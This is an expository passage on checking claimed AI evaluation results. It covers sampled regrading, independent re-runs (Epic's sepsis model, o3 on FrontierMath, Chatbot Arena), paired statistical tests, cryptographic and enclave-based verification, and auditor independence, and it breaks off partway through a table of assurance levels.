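Lindeman and Stark wrote about elections, so the following example only illustrates how their approach might apply to AI. Suppose a developer claims its model answered 1,700 of 2,000 benchmark questions correctly, or 85%. A customer requires a score above 80%. She has a file with every question, answer and mark, but can afford to have experts regrade only a few dozen answers.

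For the true score to be 80% or less, the developer must have wrongly marked at least 100 answers as right, which is 5% of the 2,000. The customer draws 59 questions at random, and her experts find no such error. If 5% of the marks were wrong in this way, the chance of this would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%,

and it would be lower if more of them were wrong. She can therefore rule out a true score of 80% or less at a 5% risk limit. If she draws only from the 1,700 answers marked as right, 50 are enough, because the same 100 errors would make up a larger share of that group.

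The developer's marks for individual questions save work here too. If the developer let her experts grade randomly chosen answers but did not disclose its own marks, they would have to count right and wrong answers, as in ballot polling, to establish that the model scores above 80%. This would take about 360 answers on average if the true score is 85%.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

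- The developer committed to the file before the draw, for example by publishing its hash, and could not predict which questions would come up.
- The file contains all 2,000 questions, and each had the same chance of selection.
- The experts can tell whether an answer is right, and they grade it without seeing the developer's mark.
- The answers came from the model in question, under the conditions that the developer reported.

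Regrading cannot test the last assumption, because the file could contain invented answers. Testing it may require repeating the whole evaluation.

If the experts find an error, the customer should not dismiss it as bad luck or start again with a new sample of 59. If she accepts one error as long as the next 34 answers have none, she gives the developer two chances to pass, which together raise the risk of wrongly passing the system to about 7.5%. A sample fixed at 93 answers from the start, with at most one error allowed, would keep that risk within the 5% limit.

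She can avoid this by choosing a rule in advance that allows for errors, such as a running score like the one in ballot polling. It starts at 1. For each answer without an error, she multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and for each answer wrongly marked as right, she multiplies it by 0.2. If 5% of the marks are wrong in this way, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1,

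so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. With no errors she can stop after 73 answers, with one error after 113 and with two after 153. She pays for this flexibility with 14 more answers than the simple test requires when there are no errors. If the score never reaches 20, her experts regrade all 2,000 answers and she uses their total.

She should also find out what caused each error. If the marking program rejects or accepts answers because of their format, the same fault may affect hundreds of questions. The developer can then correct the program and mark every answer again, but it has to publish a new hash and the customer has to draw a new sample.

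A score closer to the requirement needs more checking. If the customer required more than 84%, 20 wrong marks would be enough to change the outcome, and her experts would need to regrade 299 answers without finding a wrong mark. If the requirement were 84.9%, two wrong marks would be enough, and they would have to regrade nearly everything.

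## Having someone else repeat the evaluation

A re-run is necessary if the developer kept no record of the model's answers, if someone doubts that the model really gave the recorded answers, or if someone doubts the test itself, for example because the conditions were unusually favourable.

Whoever repeats the test has to decide what to keep from the original:

| Decision | Keeping what the developer used | Changing it |
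|---|---|---|
| Test items | Allows an item-by-item comparison, but wrong answer keys and leaked questions affect both runs | Shows whether the result extends to new cases, but the new items may be harder or easier |
| Harness | Rules out the harness as the cause of a difference, but any fault in it affects both runs | May expose a fault in the original, or introduce a new one |
| Version of the system | Tests the published claim directly | Shows what customers get, if the new version is the one on sale, but a lower score does not make the original figure false |

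Small details of the harness can change a model's score. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's score on the same multiple-choice questions can depend on whether the harness reads the text the model writes or compares the probabilities it gives to each option. An outsider who changes several things at once and gets a different score can't tell which change was responsible. It is better to repeat the original test as closely as possible and then change one thing at a time, but outsiders rarely have enough access to do this.

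### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a program that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. The AUROC is the chance that the program gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect program scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5.

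*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the program flagged a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. That works out at about 840 of roughly 2,540 cases flagged, and about 6,100 false alarms.

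Epic had used data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a small sample doesn't explain the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the definition of sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored any score that came after a clinician had intervened, because a warning at that point is of little use. One of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

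Later studies of the program also found lower figures than Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 results from three studies and got an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine came from a single study of nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The choice of hospital therefore makes a large difference even when the same researchers do the testing.

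The review also covers Epic's other products. For a program that predicts when patients will deteriorate, outsiders found 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported. For one that identifies patients who may need end-of-life care, they found 0.76, while Epic had reported 0.89. A buyer who had confirmed the first figure would still have had little evidence that the second was accurate.

### When the outsiders agreed

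Epic released a new version of the sepsis program in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic's staff had given the researchers in a video meeting. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, had also worked on the critical study of 2021, which makes it harder to attribute the agreement to bias in Epic's favor.

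The same team ran the old version in the background on the same patients and found an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. So at one health system, the old version did at least as well as Epic originally claimed.

The new program had problems even though the AUROC figures agreed. At a threshold where it caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each correct one. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at one site. Each health system had first adjusted the program using its own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well the program works without that step.

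Two other studies from 2026 kept the program and the patients the same and changed only the scoring method. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions of sepsis to 198,494 encounters and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, evaluated the model using two units of counting. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used only the highest score from each hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and the number of false alarms per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. Counting by stay shows whether the program ever flagged the right patients, while counting by prediction is closer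 to what a nurse experiences. Two honest testers who chose different units could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about Epic's figure.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch published its own results two days later, on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). It measured a score of about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

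Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if OpenAI used only 180 problems and Epoch 290, the gap is about four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. But several things had changed between the two tests:

- **The model.** OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was not the one it had shown in December, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had adapted the new version for chat and other products, and allowed it less computing power per question.
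- **The method.** Elliot Glazer, commenting for Epoch, wrote that the December announcement contained two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher one. Glazer's guesses included extreme amounts of computing, extra tools, and taking the most common of many answers.
- **The problems.** Epoch had tested o3 on a newer set of 290 problems, and OpenAI may have used an older set of 180, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

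ARC Prize's tests on a different benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, suggest how much the change of model mattered. The December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more. The released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize ran all these tests, so a change of tester can't explain the drop. OpenAI also said that the December version had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and that the released version had not trained on it directly, which may explain part of the drop.

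Epoch's 10% was close to the lower of OpenAI's own two scores, so the outside test did not refute the December announcement. But it showed that people who paid for o3 should not expect the headline figure.

OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark made the dispute worse. The company had funded FrontierMath and could access part of it, and the funding became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. A developer with this kind of access could have trained on the problems, although nothing in the two scores shows that OpenAI did.

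Nobody outside OpenAI can determine what the December version of o3 could do, because OpenAI released a different model and Epoch AI replaced the benchmark. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected benchmark of June 2026, which has 338 problems, only 12 of them public. There is also little demand for an answer, since o3 has fallen to 83rd of the 240 models in Epoch's ranking.

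### Publishing the best of many attempts

An outsider who repeats an evaluation can get a lower score even if the model and the test are unchanged, because developers tend to publish their best result. A dispute over the leaderboard Chatbot Arena illustrates this. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into a score for each AI model.

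*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only their preferred version's score. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4.

To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The site's operator replied in Arena's *Our response* that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of this size is noise. That is right, but a developer who can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one still benefits from the noise. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true score.

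More votes reduce the advantage. Arena estimates it at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. The simulation by Singh and colleagues gives much larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one also selects a better model, and that part of the gain would remain in a repeat evaluation. Arena's 11 points is therefore probably a better guide to how much of a score is luck, although Arena was assessing its own leaderboard.

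Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as the paper acknowledges. Arena says that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply ignored the main point, that developers could hide their weaker scores. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Those votes would in effect repeat the evaluation, since nobody could have used them to choose which version to release.

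### Telling a real difference from noise

Suppose a developer reports 72% on a 500-item test (360 correct answers) and an outsider gets 68% (340) on the same items.

A reader who knows only the totals has to treat them as two separate samples. The standard error of the gap is then

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 500 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. The gap of four points is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in six. The reader couldn't conclude much from it.

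Now suppose that both sides publish item-level results. The two runs got the same mark on 440 items. Of the other 60, only the developer's run was right on 40, and only the outsider's was right on 20. If the runs differed only by chance, each of the 60 items would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction, would then be about 1%, so the difference is probably real.

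Statisticians call this a paired test. If b items changed one way and c the other, the gap measured in standard errors is approximately

(b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √60 ≈ 2.6.

Pairing helps because an item that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other, so most of the variation between items cancels out. If the errors in the two runs had been unrelated, about 115 items would have changed one way and 95 the other. The formula would then give 20/√210, which is 1.4 again. Without item-level results, the test would need about 1,000 items for a four-point gap to pass the usual 5% threshold.

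The calculation assumes that each side ran the test once and published the result. If 60 items change between two typical runs of the same model, the best of five runs will be about 1.3 points above the average. A developer who published the best of five would have created about a third of the four-point gap, and the 1% figure would be too low. Both sides can avoid this problem by running the test several times and publishing every run.

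### What a lower score does not prove

A paired test can show that two runs differ, but not why. The outsider may have tested another version of the model, set a shorter time limit or counted successes differently. As the Epic and o3 cases show, the developer's figure can be accurate under its own test conditions. A lower score from the outsider is therefore weak evidence that the developer was dishonest, particularly since organisations that test the same model often report different results.

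The outside evaluator can also be the one who makes the mistake. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its high setting, the model answered only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing tasks as failures would have made the score about 30%. Neither figure would have been fair. The tasks the model finished tended to be the easier ones, so 82% was too high, and scoring it at 30% would have treated possible time-outs as failures of reasoning. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

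If the two sides cooperate, they can often find out why their results differ. They can start by reading the transcripts for the items on which the runs disagreed. If the model gave the same answer both times but received different marks, the grading caused the difference. If the outsider's transcripts break off early, the limits on time or length are the likely cause. If the answers themselves differ, each side can run a small sample with the other's harness. If the gap remains with identical settings, the models are probably different.

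Matching results also need scrutiny, because both evaluations may share the same error. Two runs scored with the same wrong answer key will produce the same wrong score, and two hospitals that exclude the same difficult patients will both find an AI system more accurate than it is in daily use.

### Cost, changed models and leaked questions

Re-running an AI benchmark can be fairly cheap. FrontierMath now allows a model up to a million tokens (fragments of text) per problem. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one run of the 285 private problems in the main set would cost at most $2,850, and five runs about $14,000. Repeating a clinical evaluation takes far longer. The study of Epic's new sepsis program covered patients who came to hospital between August 2023 and March 2025. Its results appeared in February 2026, more than three years after the program's release. By August 2025,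 Epic was already reporting that 731 hospitals used the program.

The system may also have changed or disappeared before anyone can repeat the test. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 models to voters without announcing it, while the site's official list of retired models had 47. Arena has promised to mark retired models clearly. Hospitals can adjust the new version of Epic's program to their own patients, so a re-run at one hospital may test a slightly different program from the one used at another. Developers could make re-runs easier by keeping the exact version behind each published score available for a fixed period.

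Leaked questions are harder to deal with, because a model that has memorised the answers will score as well for an outside evaluator as it did for the developer. Raza and colleagues propose discarding a benchmark's result if a measure of this contamination reaches 0.40.

Training on similar questions can raise a score too. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the same style. Increasing the share of Arena data in the training from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that an AI judge scores the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model.

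Fresh questions can reveal both problems if they are as difficult as the old ones. Evaluators can check the difficulty by giving both sets to an older model. Suppose a new model scores 85% on a published test and 75% on fresh questions, while a model trained before the test came out scores 60% and 58%. The fresh questions seem about two points harder, which leaves eight points of the new model's drop unexplained. The most likely reason is familiarity with the published test, though the fresh questions may also suit the older model better.

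## Checking evidence that has to stay secret

Evaluators keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. Other evidence is secret for different reasons. Elections hide how each person voted, because a voter who could prove her choice could sell her vote, and an employer or relative could demand the proof. A chatbot company can't publish its users' conversations, which may mention their illnesses or debts. Developers also guard a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers, because a competitor who obtained them could run the model without paying to train it.

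A publisher could show such evidence to an auditor in confidence, but everyone else would then have to rely on the auditor. Three technical methods let outsiders check a total without seeing the cases behind it:

| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end verifiable voting | The total matches the encrypted ballots on a public list | The encryption is sound, and enough voters check their ballots | Extra work for voters, and secret keys that officials must not lose |
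| Testing in attested hardware | A particular test program got this score from a particular model | The chip's maker is honest, and nobody has broken the chip | About 48 times the usual price of running the model, in a 2025 prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | A model with a particular hash gave the answers behind the score | The mathematics and the proof software are sound | About 46 minutes of computing per fragment of text, for a tiny language model in 2024 |

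### Counting votes that nobody can read

End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters confirm that their votes reach the tally unaltered. According to Jamroga and colleagues, election authorities have piloted it but have not widely adopted it for political elections. A typical system works as follows:

1. The voter chooses a candidate. The machine encrypts her choice and gives her a receipt, a short code calculated from the encrypted ballot.
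2. She either casts the ballot or challenges it. If she challenges it, the machine has to reveal how it encrypted her choice, and she can check this on another device. The challenged ballot doesn't count, and she starts again.
3. Officials publish every encrypted ballot that voters cast. She can look for her code on the list, but the code doesn't reveal her vote to anyone else.
4. When voting ends, anyone can combine the encrypted ballots into one encrypted total.
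5. Several trustees, who each hold part of the secret key, decrypt only the total. They publish a proof that they did so correctly.

A toy version of a common scheme shows how people can add up votes that they can't read. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Three trustees choose the secret numbers 2, 3 and 4. Each publishes 2 raised to the power of her own number, and the product of the three results, 6, is the public key. To encrypt a vote v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the machine picks a random number r and writes down the pair

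(2ʳ, 2ᵛ × 6ʳ).

| Vote | Random number | Encrypted ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (8, 18) |
| 0 | 5 | (9, 2) |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 12) |
| All three multiplied together | | (6, 18) |

The two encrypted yes votes look different, so an observer can't match them. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the last pair is an encryption of the sum of the votes. To decrypt it, each trustee raises the 6 in that pair to the power of her secret number. The results are 13, 9 and 8, and their product leaves the remainder 16. Since 2² × 16 leaves the remainder 18, the other number in the pair, there were two yes votes. The trustees learn this total without decrypting any single ballot.

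With numbers this small, anyone could find the trustees' secrets by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

A dishonest voter could try to encrypt 50 instead of 1. To prevent this, each ballot comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and the chance of 20 right guesses in a row is about one in a million. Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is which. Voting software does something similar with numbers to show that a ballot contains 0 or 1, and the trustees use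 another zero-knowledge proof to show that they decrypted the total correctly.

### Challenging a ballot

The proofs don't show that the machine encrypted what the voter chose. Suppose she chose yes, and the machine encrypted a no as (9, 2). If she challenges the ballot, the machine has to reveal its random number. This toy scheme needs only the numbers from 1 to 11, and of those only 5 gives a first entry of 9. With 5, a yes vote would have been (9, 4), so she can see that the machine cheated. As in VoteBox, nobody can program the machine to cheat only on the ballots that voters don't challenge.

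If voters challenge one ballot in ten at random, a machine that alters 50 ballots escapes notice with probability

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

A machine that alters only five ballots escapes detection 59% of the time, and five switched votes are enough to reverse a lead of nine. The chance of escape also rises quickly if fewer people check. If voters challenge only one ballot in a hundred, a machine that alters 50 ballots escapes 61% of the time. Voters may well check that rarely, given how few participants in the mock election reported the altered printouts.

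Jamroga and colleagues point out that challenges give the public no evidence unless people know how many voters checked, how well they checked, and whether any errors they found would have become public. Officials could publish the number of challenged ballots, but complaints would be as hard to settle as those about altered printouts.

### An election that nobody could decrypt

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its leaders with Helios, an open-source system of this kind. Its 2025 election was for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to a BBC report reprinted by SoylentNews.

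Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three parts so that no two trustees could read the votes by themselves. One trustee then permanently lost his part. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) quotes the association's statement that it was "technically impossible" to obtain or verify the result. Likewise, if the trustee whose number is 4 in the toy scheme loses it, the other two can supply 13 and 9 but not the 8 needed to complete the product.

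The association reran the election, with voting until 20 December. It replaced the trustee, wrote down a procedure for handling the keys, and changed the system so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result (also reported in Schneier 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). One way to do this is to give each trustee a point on a straight line and make the key the height where the line crosses the vertical axis. Any two points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible key.

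Suppose each trustee has a 1% chance of losing her part, independently of the others. If all three parts are needed, the chance that nobody can decrypt the result is about one in 34. If two are enough, it is about one in 3,400, but two dishonest trustees could then read individual ballots. They couldn't announce a false total, because they couldn't produce a valid proof for it. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested having five trustees, any three of whom could decrypt. Two trustees alone then couldn't read the votes, and the chance of failure would be about one in 100,000.

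The lost key didn't produce a wrong winner, so in that sense the system failed safely. But if an official had gone missing in a paper election, the ballots could still have been counted.

Encryption may also weaken with time. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break the widely used RSA encryption. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) reported on 30 November that there was still no evidence of this. In a smaller but better documented advance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards institute was evaluating, and HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

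In an election, a future break in the cryptography would threaten secrecy more than the count, because it couldn't change a total that observers had already checked. But anyone who had saved the public list could then read the ballots on it and, if the list also named the voters, learn how each of them voted.

### Testing a model inside sealed hardware

An AI developer may refuse to hand over a model's weights, and the auditor may refuse to hand over the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending both to an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or change it. When the enclave starts, a secure chip calculates a hash of the software inside and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. Outsiders can check this signed statement, called an attestation, with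 the manufacturer's public key.

The evaluation has five steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The enclave starts and publishes an attestation together with a new encryption key.
3. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model with the key and sends it. The auditor sends the program and questions in the same way.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single aggregate figure.
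5. The enclave publishes another attestation, which links the figure to hashes of the model, the program and the questions.

The developer can no longer alter the score or swap in a different model without changing a hash. But the public sees only a hash of the test program, and a fake program would receive an equally valid attestation, so people have to trust that the regulator has read the code. They also get no breakdown of the score unless the auditor writes the program to produce one.

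Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that usually runs such models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12. The paper's conclusion gives the cost ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the one for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

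For a model of this size, time is a bigger problem than money. If it answered 500 questions with 1,000 tokens each, the test would take about 75 hours and cost $29 in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not test one.

Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model because memory was limited. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original. The enclave can certify that it made the compressed model from the original, and they argue that this makes testing the compressed version a valid approximation. Singh's finding that equal scores can hide different answers gives reason to doubt this.

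Everyone has to trust the hardware's supplier, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, including one published in 2025 that gives the processor false information about where data sits in memory. The parties can run the test on hardware from several suppliers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But this increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave would expose the model and the questions.

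### Proving a score with mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs can let a checker rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, convert a model into a long list of equations that describe every step of its calculation. The developer then runs the test and produces, for each answer, a proof that a model with a particular hash gave that answer to that question. The proofs are short and quick to check, and they don't reveal the weights.

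Producing them is slow:

| Model | Parameters | Time to produce one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Part of an image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

The language model has fewer parameters than the image generator but performs about four times as many operations. It also needs a separate proof for every token. Proving an answer of 100 tokens would take about 77 hours on one machine, though several machines could work on different tokens at once. A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine. The Llama model that Schnabl and colleagues tested in an enclave has 32,000 times as many parameters as this language model.

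Researchers have since tried to lower the cost, for example by proving only selected parts of a calculation or by combining proofs with enclaves. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) still judges proofs for leading models to be orders of magnitude too slow and expensive for commercial use, and estimates that practical versions are roughly five to ten years away.

If a developer publishes every answer with its proof, outsiders can calculate their own breakdowns, but competitors can use the answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead prove only the overall accuracy and hide the answers, but outsiders then couldn't discover a bias like that of the face-classification program, even though the proof would be valid.

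### What cloud companies offer

Ansari studied the documentation of four companies that sell access to AI models, as it stood in May 2026. Amazon, Google and OpenAI offered customers tools for evaluating models, but none signed the results cryptographically. OpenAI planned to shut its tool down on 30 November 2026. Ansari does not list the fourth company, Anthropic, as offering such a tool.

A signature would take far fewer resources than an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof. It would show that a result came from the company's platform and that nobody had edited it since, although the reader would still have to trust the platform. Anthropic and Google already have the technology, since they sign parts of a model's reasoning so that their own servers can recognise them later.

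None of the four offers attested hardware through its ordinary service for running models, even though Amazon and Google both sell enclaves. Ansari thinks this could change in two to three years and attributes the delay to commercial decisions rather than missing technology. These forecasts are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of Ansari's 20 mechanisms, gave five the same rating, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

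### Valid proofs of misleading scores

All three methods show that someone carried out a calculation as described, but not that it was the right calculation. South and colleagues write that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An enclave would have certified the scores on the airline benchmark even though the benchmark contained faulty tasks.

A proof can also be valid for a model that nobody would want to use. South and colleagues observe that it shows only that a model with the stated score exists. A developer could build a model that had memorised the answers to a public test and prove a score of 100%, or test 27 versions and publish a proof for the best. If the questions are also secret, the reader doesn't know what the score measures. South and colleagues think it is more useful to compare two models on the same hidden questions, with a hash to confirm that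 the questions didn't change.

The evidence may be incomplete too. Suppose a chatbot company uses an enclave to count harmful answers in a million private conversations and publishes only the total. The enclave's attestation can prove that the count was done correctly, but not that the company supplied every conversation. It would still be valid if the company left out the 1,000 worst. To detect the omission, outsiders would need a cryptographic commitment to each conversation, made when it took place, or a separate count of the conversations.

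A proven score also doesn't show that customers are using the tested model, since a company could test an expensive model and then serve a cheaper one. Schnabl and colleagues address this by also running the customer's model in an enclave, which checks the model's hash against the public log and attaches an attestation to every answer. South and colleagues let customers challenge an answer after receiving it, and the company then has to prove that the tested model could have produced it. Suppose customers challenge one answer in 1,000 at random, and a cheaper model has given 5,000 answers that the tested model would not have given. The probability that the company goes undetected is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

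The same weights can perform differently in different harnesses, as GPT-6 Astra's scores showed. A customer who wants the performance a developer has proven therefore needs evidence about the model's instructions, tools and settings as well as its weights.

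## Choosing the auditor and what the auditor may see

Cryptographic checks can tie a score to a particular model, but they can't show how a company chose its tests or how it uses models that it never releases. An auditor has to go into the company to learn these things. The value of her report depends largely on who appoints and pays her, what she may see, what she may publish, and what happens if she finds a serious problem.

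### Who appoints and pays

In the simplest arrangement, the company chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer can choose the auditor instead, or a regulator can use its own staff. Funding can also come from other sources, such as a charity or a levy on the whole industry.

Makers of American voting machines choose and pay the laboratories that test their machines, but the Election Assistance Commission must accredit those laboratories. In the summer of 2006, the commission temporarily barred Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, from approving new machines. Officials had found that Ciber was not following its quality-control procedures and could not document that it had run every required test. A manufacturer that wants a certificate quickly has little reason to complain about a laboratory that skips tests, so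 the check had to come from a body that the manufacturers did not pay.

Boeing's own employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. A program on the aircraft called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and it played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but it means that the regulator may hear of a problem only if employees report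 it despite their employer's wish to avoid delays.

To keep AI auditors independent, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the lead auditor should own no shares in the company and that her fee should not depend on what she finds. They consider these rules insufficient, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable report. Other professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees, but there are so few leading AI developers that an auditor could easily exceed such a limit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the industry to move away from payment by the audited company. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain business if the proposals succeeded.

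Anthropic's first choice of auditor shows how hard it is to avoid commercial ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work if they have other significant business with the same developer.

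Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. The nonprofit Transluce will take no money from OpenAI for a similar assignment, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. An evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it doesn't pay her.

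### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Each level gives the auditor all the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level and duration | What the auditors can see | What they do | What they can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its interface, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Run their own tests and interview key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
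| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, incident records and staff from many departments | Repeat some of the company's tests and check that the tested model is the one in use | Negligence, selective reporting and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | All models and training data, and internal messages about safety | Monitor continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware |
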